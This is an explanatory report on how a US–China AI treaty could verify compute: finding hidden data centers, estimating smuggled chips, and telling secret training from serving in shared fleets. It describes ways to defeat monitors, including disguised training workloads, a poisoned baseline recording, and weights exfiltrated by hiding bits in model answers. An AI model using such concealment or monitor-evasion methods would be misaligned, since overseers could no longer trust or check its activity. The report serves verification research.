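| Amazon's New Carlisle site, Trainium | 789 | 127 | 152–190 |
| Nvidia H100 | 679 | 147 | 177–221 |
| Huawei Horinger, Ascend 910B and 910C | 476 | 210 | 252–315 |

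A hidden cluster of Huawei's chips would need about two and a half times as much power as an equally capable cluster of the newest Nvidia chips. That difference may grow. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts in 2028. At that ratio, the goal quantity would need only 44 megawatts, compared with about 250 megawatts at the ratio implied by Epoch AI's projection for Horinger in the same year.

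An owner could also split the cluster among five buildings with 20,000 H100e each. Each building would need about 23 megawatts of IT power at the Abilene rate, and the owner could train one model across all five by using methods that need little communication between buildings.

### Satellite images

States can search for sites this large without the consent of the state observed, using satellites, intelligence and other methods of their own, known as national technical means. Commercial satellite images are good enough for much of this work.

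Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Its researchers usually start with a clue about a site's location. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized buildings like the ones Amazon had built in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers near one that Meta was building in Ohio.

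Once it has a site, Epoch AI estimates the power from the cooling equipment:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

A cooling unit's capacity can be estimated from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. For one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two fans each, the estimate was 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

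The usual error is larger. Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, while manufacturers' specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its model's result was 77–118% of that figure, but Epoch had tuned the model on the same data. Misidentifying the cooling system can cause much larger errors. Treating Microsoft's air-cooled Fairwater site in Wisconsin as having evaporative towers gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building.

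An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the estimate for a 116-megawatt site between 83 and 162 megawatts. Even an exact power figure would leave the site's computing capacity uncertain, because 116 megawatts could run about 55,000 H100e of Huawei's chips or 136,000 H100e of the chips in Colossus 2. Images can therefore identify a building that needs an explanation, but they can't show that it contains a goal quantity.

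Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia shows how much analysts can learn from this method without access to a site. According to Epoch AI, builders cleared the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Analysts inferred this from blurred colors on the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were moving. In March 2026, water vapor above some of the towers suggested that they were still operating. At another building, a crane overhead and the absence of vapor suggested that work was unfinished. By August 2026, the site had an estimated 81,000 H100e, a little less than the goal quantity. But Huawei wasn't hiding the site, since the land clearing followed an official ceremony.

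Small sites are the main gap in satellite monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on data centers of at least 50–100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in cities or existing buildings with no distinctive features. Epoch AI also warns that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute. Some larger clusters are hard to recognize too. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists adds that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors and that substations in hot countries may be too.

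Searching a whole country is also much harder than examining a known address. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices for commercial satellite images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million, and someone would still have to distinguish data centers from factories. It would make more sense to look for newly cleared land in free, low-resolution images first and then buy detailed images of those sites, although this would miss a cluster installed in an existing building.

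### Heat, electricity and construction permits

Infrared images could help find data centers in buildings that look ordinary. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because computing equipment gives off heat that is difficult to mask. A 139-megawatt facility on 20 hectares would release about 700 watts per square meter, not far below the intensity of strong midday sunlight. But steel mills also give off a great deal of heat, and an owner could try to hide a data center's heat by building underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water.

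The evidence from existing data centers is weaker than this arithmetic suggests. One study used NASA satellite data from 2004 to 2024 and found that the land surface at data centers warmed by about 2°C on average when they began operating. Masley disputes the result in a blog post. Replacing a field with roofs and asphalt also warms the surface, so a temperature rise alone is weak evidence of what is inside. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine whether a site is running, but it already knows the site's location, and a treaty inspector would need permission to fly a drone over another country. None of these sources establishes how large a data center must be for infrared satellites to detect it.

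Electricity records are more precise if someone can get them. A 139-megawatt site running at 70% of its capacity would use about 210 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. The company supplying the power would know this but foreign governments usually wouldn't, so Wasil and colleagues suggest either obtaining grid data by espionage or agreeing to put meters on the grid. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check for exaggeration. National totals can reveal a discrepancy in a whole economy, but one data center is far too small to show up in them. Inspectors would need records for each substation or large customer, and a site beside its own power plant might not appear in grid data.

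In the United States, construction permits fill some of these gaps. Data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. Epoch AI can often learn from this permit how many generators a site will have and how powerful each will be. Some permit applications include blueprints. For Stargate Abilene, permits, company statements and images together gave six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

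Permits can reveal even small sites where governments require and publish them, but only if applicants are honest. A local government announcement in China helped Epoch AI date the completion of a building at Horinger, but a government running a secret project could withhold such announcements. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's totals for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

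### Customs records and smuggled chips

The largest known case of AI chips going missing from formal records is the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs data show $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

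Other records give partial counts. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes smugglers who labeled shipments as tea or toys (CNAS, 2025). The think tank also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit networks, traced chips through six months of government and trade records (C4ADS, 2026). It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so it believes its findings almost certainly understate the total.

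Epoch AI used two kinds of evidence to estimate the whole flow through the end of 2025. The first was evidence of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news investigations alleged that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted in total, mostly in two cases involving Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro. In the Supermicro case, the larger of the two, American prosecutors accused company employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100e.

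Epoch then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that investigators had detected about 25% of diverted compute, with a range from 10% to 80%. It chose this rate partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). Its median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

The second kind of evidence was resale inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypassed these sellers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e. Combining the two methods gave the following estimates:

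| Year | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.29 million |
| Both years | about 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The median is more than six goal quantities and would be about a third of China's compute. The newsletter ChinaTalk earlier estimated 452,000 H100e, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both draw on the same 2024 CNAS estimate.

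The detection rate is the most important assumption. If the same allegations represented 10% of all diversion instead of 80%, the implied total would be eight times as large. Even the low end of the range is almost three goal quantities, so a treaty body should assume that an organized network can move that many chips without the authorities stopping it.

The evidence also came mostly from sales and shipments. Epoch AI made its estimate without finding the buildings where these chips run, even though 660,000 H100e would need about 760 megawatts of IT power at the Abilene rate, more than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has. Some of the chips may well be in data centers that are already known.

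Much of this evidence would be missing for chips that never cross a border. If one country makes the processor and memory, packages them and installs the finished chip, no foreign customs office records a shipment. Customs data could still show imports of chip-making machines, materials or memory, but investigators could only use it to estimate the maximum number of chips the country could make. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a way to evade customs analysis.

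A company that makes chips for its own use also doesn't need brokers or online sellers. Epoch AI notes that journalists find internal schemes harder to investigate than a market whose sellers are looking for customers. A detection rate of 25% may therefore be too optimistic for in-house chips unless inspectors have access to the factories. But the smugglers in these cases didn't face a treaty body with plant inspectors and a chip registry, so the smuggling figures don't show how well such a system would work.

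### Intelligence and reports by employees

Intelligence agencies can use sources that outsiders can't, including intercepted messages and informants. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, more than two years before the plant began enriching uranium. But agencies can also miss a great deal, as they did with Iraq's earlier nuclear program. How well they track AI chips is mostly secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* can only express hope that the American government has a credible private estimate of China's compute.

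There is no fixed minimum size for a cluster that intelligence agencies can detect. One informant could expose a cluster of a few hundred chips, but a much larger one could go unnoticed if nobody with access talked. An intelligence agency may also be unable to share its evidence without revealing the source, so intelligence is better for choosing where to request a challenge inspection than for proving a violation.

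Employees could report hidden chips directly to the treaty body. Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous channels, legal protection and rewards. They cite the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money shared $83 million after the company agreed to pay $415 million.

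A large project has many potential informants. If, for illustration, each person who knows about a hidden cluster has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 63% for 200 people but less than 10% for 20. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because everyone at a site may face the same threats. Many workers may also know too little to recognize a violation. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state could block employees from contacting the treaty body or keep the project small. Rewards and legal protection abroad would be of little use to someone who couldn't leave the country.

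Regular private interviews would let employees speak up without having to contact anyone. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors question staff about their work, as they do at nuclear plants and banks, and argues that this and other simple checks would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible at known laboratories, but an undeclared site would have no inspectors. Inspectors should therefore also interview people whose work might bring them into contact with such a site, such as chip designers, packaging technicians and network engineers. These interviews are especially valuable for an in-house chip program, because the company's own staff replace many of the outside sellers who would otherwise know about the chips.

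### How likely detection is, and how soon

The published percentages only approximate the chance of finding a deliberately hidden site. Epoch AI's 25% is an assumption about past smuggling. Epoch AI also estimates that its directory covered 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a range from 30% to 79%. That figure could understate the chance of finding a hidden site because Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites in the United States and hasn't tried to find everything, or overstate it because most of the owners it studies aren't hiding.

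Using several methods should improve the chance of finding an undeclared site. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance, together they would have a 78% chance. But the same site may be hard for all three to detect. For example, a cluster in an old factory might have no visible construction, an existing grid connection and a plausible reason for its heat. The combined chance could then be much closer to 40%.

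When a search finds a site matters as much as whether it finds it. The first building at Horinger took about 20 months from land clearing to operation, and Epoch AI estimates that buildings there take about two years on average from the start of the shell. For a building that is already complete, it allows three months to install the servers. Suppose a search has a 5% chance of finding a site in each month of construction or operation. A new site that takes 24 months to build and then runs a 90-day training job would have a 75% chance of being found before the job ended. A cluster installed in an existing building in three months and running the same job would have a 26% chance.

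Those odds might still deter some violations. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a principle from cryptography, in which a cheater who wants to remain hidden is deterred when:

$$\text{chance of detection} \times \text{cost of being caught} > \text{expected gain}$$

To deter cheating, the loss from being caught would have to be at least a third larger than the gain if the chance of detection were 75%, and almost four times as large if it were 26%. A government that expected a decisive military advantage, or doubted that the other side would respond, might take the risk in either case.

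Wasil and colleagues call for exercises in which one team tries to evade a verification system. The parties could use these to replace the assumed 5% with a measured rate. One team would set up small test clusters in ordinary buildings, and another would search for them under a time limit. The parties should publish only the success rate, since a detailed account of what worked would also help someone trying to hide a real cluster.

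## Checking what a shared fleet is used for

A chip owner can break an agreement without hiding any chips. Google, for example, uses its own software to assign machines to search, advertising, cloud jobs or training new models, so it could start a forbidden training run on chips that inspectors had already counted.

Most of the checks are meant to distinguish training, which changes a model's parameters, from inference, which runs a finished model. Inference for users or customers is called serving.

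### How much of Google's compute DeepMind uses

Google doesn't publish how it divides its compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the share that went to Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 in four steps:

1. Google owned about 5 million H100e, including 3.7 million in TPUs and 1.2 million in Nvidia chips.
2. About 69% of this was running, because Google was still installing the newest chips. That left 3.42 million.
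3. Alphabet's finance chief had said that Google Cloud used about half of the company's machine-learning compute.
4. Epoch assumed that DeepMind and its models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half.

$$3.42\ \text{million} \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.58\ \text{million H100e}$$

The fourth step is the weakest, and Epoch admits that it took "significant guesswork". The cloud half includes some DeepMind work because businesses buy access to Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, through Google Cloud. Epoch thinks this work took less than 1 million H100e, because all of Anthropic's inference probably took less than that and Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did. For the other half, Epoch cites $16.8 billion of shared expenses in 2025 that Alphabet says are mainly for AI research, and a SemiAnalysis estimate that about 40% of Google's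 compute went to DeepMind's training.

The resulting range, from 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e, is about fifteen goal quantities wide. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how much training DeepMind did, because it would include the compute that serves Gemini to users. The estimate is also for a single date, and an owner can reassign its machines at any time.

### Capacity that becomes free at night

Consider a third invented company, Cedar, with a declared fleet of 1 million H100e that is fully busy serving customers during the day. For eight hours each night, demand falls by 30%. The capacity this frees is:

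$$300{,}000 \times \frac{8}{24} = 100{,}000\ \text{H100e running full time}$$

This equals the goal quantity. Cedar could use it to complete a secret run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in about 90 days without moving any chip from its declared location. In practice, the run would take somewhat longer, because Cedar would have to save the partly trained model each morning and reload it each night, and the free chips would probably be spread over several sites.

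Heavy chip use at night would not be suspicious by itself, since Cedar might be processing video or retraining its search-ranking models. To catch the secret run, inspectors need to notice when about 10% of a fleet's daily work differs from what the owner declared.

### Scheduler logs and compute accounting

The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, can log each job's program, chips, start and end times, and customer. Owners need much of this information anyway, so sharing it adds little overhead. Sharing logs works for any brand of chip because the scheduler is ordinary software.

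Inspectors can check whether a log is complete through compute accounting: adding up the compute used by the declared jobs and comparing the total with the fleet's capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that an owner could use this method to prove it took no part in a forbidden training run, by showing that none of its jobs contributed to the run and that together they account for all of its capacity.

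The table shows three logs that Cedar might submit for one day, in millions of H100e-hours.

| | Honest log | Training logged as idle time | Training logged as serving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Declared serving | 21.6 | 21.6 | 24.0 |
| Declared idle time | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| **Declared total** | **24.0** | **24.0** | **24.0** |
| Secret training | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

All three logs add up to the fleet's capacity. A power meter could expose the second log. At the efficiency of the Abilene data center, 300,000 H100e would draw roughly 350 megawatts when busy and much less when idle. The third log is harder to disprove because the chips really are busy.

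Power readings can also put an upper bound on how much computation an owner could have hidden. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives such a bound using measurements on Nvidia A100s. The bound is tighter if the owner also declares which number format its jobs use.

A log is weak evidence without such checks, because the owner controls the software that writes it. Scher and Thiergart warn that jobs from apparently unrelated cloud customers could be parts of one training run, split up in sequence or in parallel. The log could also reveal customers' secrets. Google's log, for example, would show when its competitor Anthropic was training and on how many TPUs. Google could replace customer names with codes, but a very large customer might still be easy to recognize.

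### Recognizing training from power and utilization

Training leaves physical traces that inference doesn't. Inference passes data forward through the model. Training also runs a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimizer update then applies the changes.

Four studies from 2026 tested whether an observer could recognize training without seeing the model or its data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, on 1,404 runs. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. Taking the readings didn't measurably slow the GPUs, while a more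 detailed Nvidia profiling tool, they write, adds 1,200–5,300% to a program's running time.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They found that the optimizer update was the clearest sign of training.

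Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe on an H200. The monitor needed no examples of forbidden work because it learned what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data center. Their program looks for the rhythm that large training runs produce by alternating between computing and communicating about once a second.

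| Study | Samples per second | Hardware | Main result | Against the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | Nine Nvidia GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million | One Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | 200,000 | One Nvidia H200 | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | Same, but no disguise was tuned to the monitor |
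| Kimpson and colleagues | 2 or more | Simulation | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

These results are promising, but the experiments were much simpler than monitoring a shared fleet. Kimpson tested one small model on one GPU, and the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idle time. At that rate, a million monitored GPUs would produce about 114,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for simultaneous alarms on thousands of connected chips, because a large training run should cause them and unrelated errors shouldn't. None of the hardware studies tested this on a large cluster.

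In the data center that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, the main training run accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. Cedar's secret run would use only about 30% at night, and the other chips' activity could hide the pattern of its power use. Separate meters for each hall would make the run easier to detect if Cedar concentrated it in a few halls.

Even imperfect monitoring would make cheating less efficient. The only disguise that evaded the simulated meter varied the amount of work in each training step. In small experiments, training this way needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. Cedar's 100,000 free H100e would then accomplish only as much as 27,000–52,000 used normally. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%.

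For in-house chips, an external probe is more trustworthy than the chip's own readings. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their method works only if the owner can't forge the readings, which requires protected hardware and cryptographic signatures. An owner that designs the chip would also design those protections. But all three hardware experiments used Nvidia GPUs. Their classifier recognized undisguised training with at least 99.4% accuracy on Nvidia GPU models it had never seen, but that doesn't show how well it would work on a TPU or Trainium. Inspectors would first need to record examples on those chips.

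Kimpson's method partly avoids this problem because inspectors record the declared work on the owner's own chips. But the owner could secretly train a model during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recording used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely. The monitor also raised no alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no warning. They would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with a training job that closely resembles the declared work.

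Power measurements can also reveal secrets. Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no model parameters or user data, but faster measurements are riskier. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's design and parameters from physical signals. Their own classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one sample in 256, so inspectors could use a much slower probe. Someone would still have to test what the slower recordings could reveal.

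### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The taps would compute a hash of all the traffic, and the owner would keep the traffic. Later, an inspector could pick a hash and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the owner had altered the data, it would no longer match the hash.

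The purpose is to stop an owner from secretly taking the results of an undeclared job out of the cluster. A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 2 terabytes. If Cedar sent that file over a tapped cable, an inspector could demand to see it.

Cedar could try to hide the file in ordinary traffic instead. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites a method for hiding messages in small variations in a model's answers. If Cedar could hide one bit in each word fragment its models produced, it would need 16 trillion fragments to send the whole file, which would take 16 days at a trillion fragments a day. The gateway device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would remove signals hidden in the timing and headers of messages, but inspectors would need another way to check the content of the answers.

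This is a design, so its accuracy has not been measured. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps at the edge of a cluster don't depend on the brand of chip. Most of the data would stay with the owner unless an inspector asked for it.

Taps between the chips would give stronger evidence because they would capture the traffic of the training run itself. They would also be much harder to build. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Taps on a full pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs would have to handle tens of petabits per second. Because Google designed the interconnect, it would also have to explain how to read the traffic.

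### Recomputing a sample of the work

In recomputation, inspectors rerun a random sample of the declared work on machines they trust and compare the results. If 10% of Cedar's serving records were invented and would fail this test, checking 29 records at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one invented record.

But Cedar could hide training without inventing any records. It could serve its real nighttime customers with 700,000 H100e, log the job as having used 1 million, and train in secret on the other 300,000. Every answer would still match when inspectors reran a sample, so they would also have to time the sample and ask why Cedar needed 43% more chip time than they did. Cedar could reply that its software is inefficient, and Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a job should run as an open research problem. Rerunning the work also makes power readings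 more useful, since Kimpson reports that doing so sharply lowers the upper bound on hidden compute.

Comparing results is hard because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds 0.4 again, it rounds down each time and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds up to 1,001. *Hawkeye* (2026) attributes such differences on Nvidia GPUs largely to unpublished details of their Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices.

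A verifier who reruns a calculation can deal with rounding differences in two ways. The first, described in *DiFR* (2025), is to run the declared model on the same input, with the same settings and random seed, and test statistically whether the results differ by more than rounding would normally cause. A larger difference could mean that the owner used another model or a less precise number format. The second is to reproduce the calculation exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that modern inference software gives results that are identical to the last bit if the verifier knows all the factors that affect them. Exact matching is better where possible because it leaves less room for hidden messages.

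Training is harder to replay exactly, so *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the corrections calculated during training, and allows small differences up to a limit set by experiment. It checks only part of the work to reduce the computation needed.

For in-house chips, inspectors could recompute the work on their sealed reference chips. The arithmetic should match, but the reference chips would still run the owner's firmware, so inspectors should also repeat some of the work on another company's hardware, allowing for differences in rounding. If the owner published exactly how its chips round and add, any other computer could in principle reproduce the results, though perhaps slowly.

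Recomputing 0.1% of Cedar's work would take only about 1,000 H100e. This method puts secrets at greater risk than any other, because inspectors need the model and the inputs. Baker and colleagues propose recomputing on small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

### Separate machines for serving and training

An agreement could also require owners to keep serving and training on separate machines. Inspectors would then limit the serving machines to make them poorly suited to training. Article VII of the MIRI draft treaty would let the treaty body restrict the bandwidth between chips, as well as their computing speed, memory bandwidth and number formats.

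Within a site, limits on the bandwidth between chips are the most promising of these, because large training runs depend on fast links. Restricting number formats is less likely to help. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could reliably separate training from inference, since companies have trained large models in 8-bit arithmetic.

Inspectors could remove or seal cables on any brand of chip without learning anything about the models or users. Google's split between TPU 8t training chips and TPU 8i serving chips would make it easier to separate training from serving. But a chip labeled for serving might still be able to train a model, so inspectors would have to test it.

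The owner would lose flexibility. If Cedar couldn't use its serving machines for anything else at night, it would waste 2.4 million H100e-hours a day. Epoch AI suggests that DeepMind's TPUs cost Google less than $1 per H100e-hour. At $1 per hour, the idle time would cost Cedar $2.4 million a day, or almost $900 million a year. Cedar could reduce the loss by giving the machines other declared work that doesn't need fast links, such as processing video.

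### Layers, treaty terms and pilots

No single method is reliable enough to check what a shared fleet is used for. Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters, supported by recomputation. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

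The paper argues that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so the system would still work if one failed. The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, while the technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers had made substantial progress. For a shared fleet, inspectors should interview the people who run the scheduler, since they would probably know about a secret job that took 30% of the fleet every night.

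Article VII of the MIRI draft leaves the choice of methods to the treaty body's technical staff. They could use inspectors, cameras, on-chip mechanisms, declared workloads, recomputation at the treaty body's own facility, or measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these methods couldn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

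That last rule would give owners a strong reason to make their chips easy to verify, but it would be very hard to apply to a shared fleet. If inspectors couldn't tell what Google's TPUs were doing, they might have to shut down the machines that run its search engine and cloud business. A government might reject the agreement to avoid that risk. Separating training machines from the rest would make the rule easier to accept, because inspectors could shut down only the training machines.

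Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots that have begun to test these methods together. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation system that uses network taps and the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site with racks of Nvidia H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat Lucid's methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The article doesn't report results from either pilot. Both use merchant chips, so even if they succeed, more work will be needed on in-house hardware.

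### Ranking models, reinforcement learning and user data

A classifier that correctly separates training from inference doesn't help inspectors check compliance when the training is legal. For example, companies train large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that only about half of Meta's 1.7 million H100e of running chips served its main AI laboratory at the end of 2025, with a range from a third to four-fifths. Much of the rest went to these ranking models, some of which Meta trains on thousands of GPUs.

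A limit on operations is also hard to apply to a model that never stops training. A ranking model trained continuously on 10,000 H100e at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. The treaty body would have to exempt such models or make owners retrain them much less. If they were exempt, Cedar could simply declare its secret run as one of them, so inspectors would need to recompute samples of the training and check that the resulting model ranked posts or advertisements. Kimpson's approach could help, because it tests whether work matches its declaration, but inspectors would have to record every declared workload. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with many models.

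Reinforcement learning creates the opposite problem, because much of this training looks like serving. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and an optimizer update makes the successful answers more likely. If generating answers takes 80% of the compute, Cedar could do that part on 80,000 H100e of its serving machines and use only 20,000 H100e elsewhere for the updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

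The closest evidence comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who disguised training by mixing it with up to 20 times as much inference. Their classifier caught 87–100% of these disguises, even when it hadn't seen the particular one before. But those GPUs were still updating model weights, so the classifier might miss a machine that only generates answers and makes no updates.

Inspectors could also look for changes in a model's parameters. The machines generating answers would need new parameters after the updates, while an ordinary serving machine can run the same model for weeks. If Cedar had declared a fixed model, recomputed answers would stop matching the originals once the parameters had changed enough. Scher and Thiergart also suggest monitoring changes to a model's parameters in memory, which they think could be ready in less than three years. Cedar could get around both checks by declaring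 frequent product updates, so the agreement should require it to explain where each new version came from.

Recomputing real serving work also requires users' requests, which may contain medical questions, private letters or company secrets. Privacy laws often limit who may receive such data and how long a company may keep it, and sharing it with a foreign treaty body would be particularly sensitive. Inspectors could avoid this problem by sending their own requests as ordinary customers. But Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner might recognize these tests, and that the tests wouldn't reveal models the company used only internally.

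A better arrangement would be to recompute the sample inside the owner's data center, on a small cluster that both sides had secured, and let only the result, "match" or "mismatch", leave the building. The owner would still have to keep each request until the inspectors had chosen their sample. If the inspectors chose a sample every day, the owner could delete the rest within a day or two.

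## Applying the checks to Huawei and Alibaba

An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover Huawei and Alibaba, which ship more accelerators than any other Chinese designers. They pose different problems for an inspector. Huawei is an unlisted hardware maker that supplies much of China's technology industry, while Alibaba is a listed cloud company that seems to keep most of its chips in its own data centers.

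### Huawei's owners, factories and customers

Huawei says its employees own the company through a trade union committee, so it has no outside shareholders who could demand figures. The government's most visible influence is over Huawei's customers. According to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. Regulators also privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

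Huawei's AI chip customers include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Alibaba's data centers therefore hold Huawei's chips as well as its own. An inspector with access to both companies could compare Huawei's sales with Alibaba's purchases.

SMIC, a separate listed company, makes most of the processors that Huawei now gets from within China, but that may change. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believe that Huawei also owns and operates several new plants, and cite reporting that these could together outproduce SMIC. They describe a growing network of related shell companies, and Tom's Hardware calls the ownership of two of the plants unclear. If Huawei does own the plants, it could take a processor from wafer to data hall without an invoice from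 any outside company.

Outsiders can locate only a small part of Huawei's Ascend computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend chips from 2024 and 2025 total about 710,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The 81,000 H100e at Huawei's Horinger site would be about 11% of that total even if every chip there dated from those two years.

### The estimates for 2025

Published estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei produced or shipped in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The highest is from the market research firm IDC, which counts shipments in China, and is reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks*. Epoch AI collects most of the others. The two main models were the 910B and the newer 910C, which has about twice the computing power. The last column applies Epoch's conversion to each analyst's mix of the two models.

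| Source | Total Ascends | 910B | 910C | Approximate H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IDC | 812,000 | not given | not given | |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | not given | not given | 70,000–150,000 |

Bernstein's banking analysts counted only 13% fewer chips than SemiAnalysis, but their mix of chips implies 30% less computing power. The gap of about 170,000 H100e exceeds the goal quantity of 100,000, although the two figures are based on different number formats.

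The top three rows are not independent findings. Epoch gave SemiAnalysis's work more weight because it was more detailed, so the agreement between their two estimates adds little. IDC's count is better support because IDC compiles its own shipment data, but it may have talked to some of the same suppliers.

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. In that case, the department's figure of 200,000 and the higher estimate of 800,000 could both be right, and roughly 600,000 of the chips would have contained a foreign processor or memory. Patel and colleagues reject the department's figure outright. They calculate that SMIC could make more than a million processor dies by giving Ascend less than 10% of its advanced capacity.

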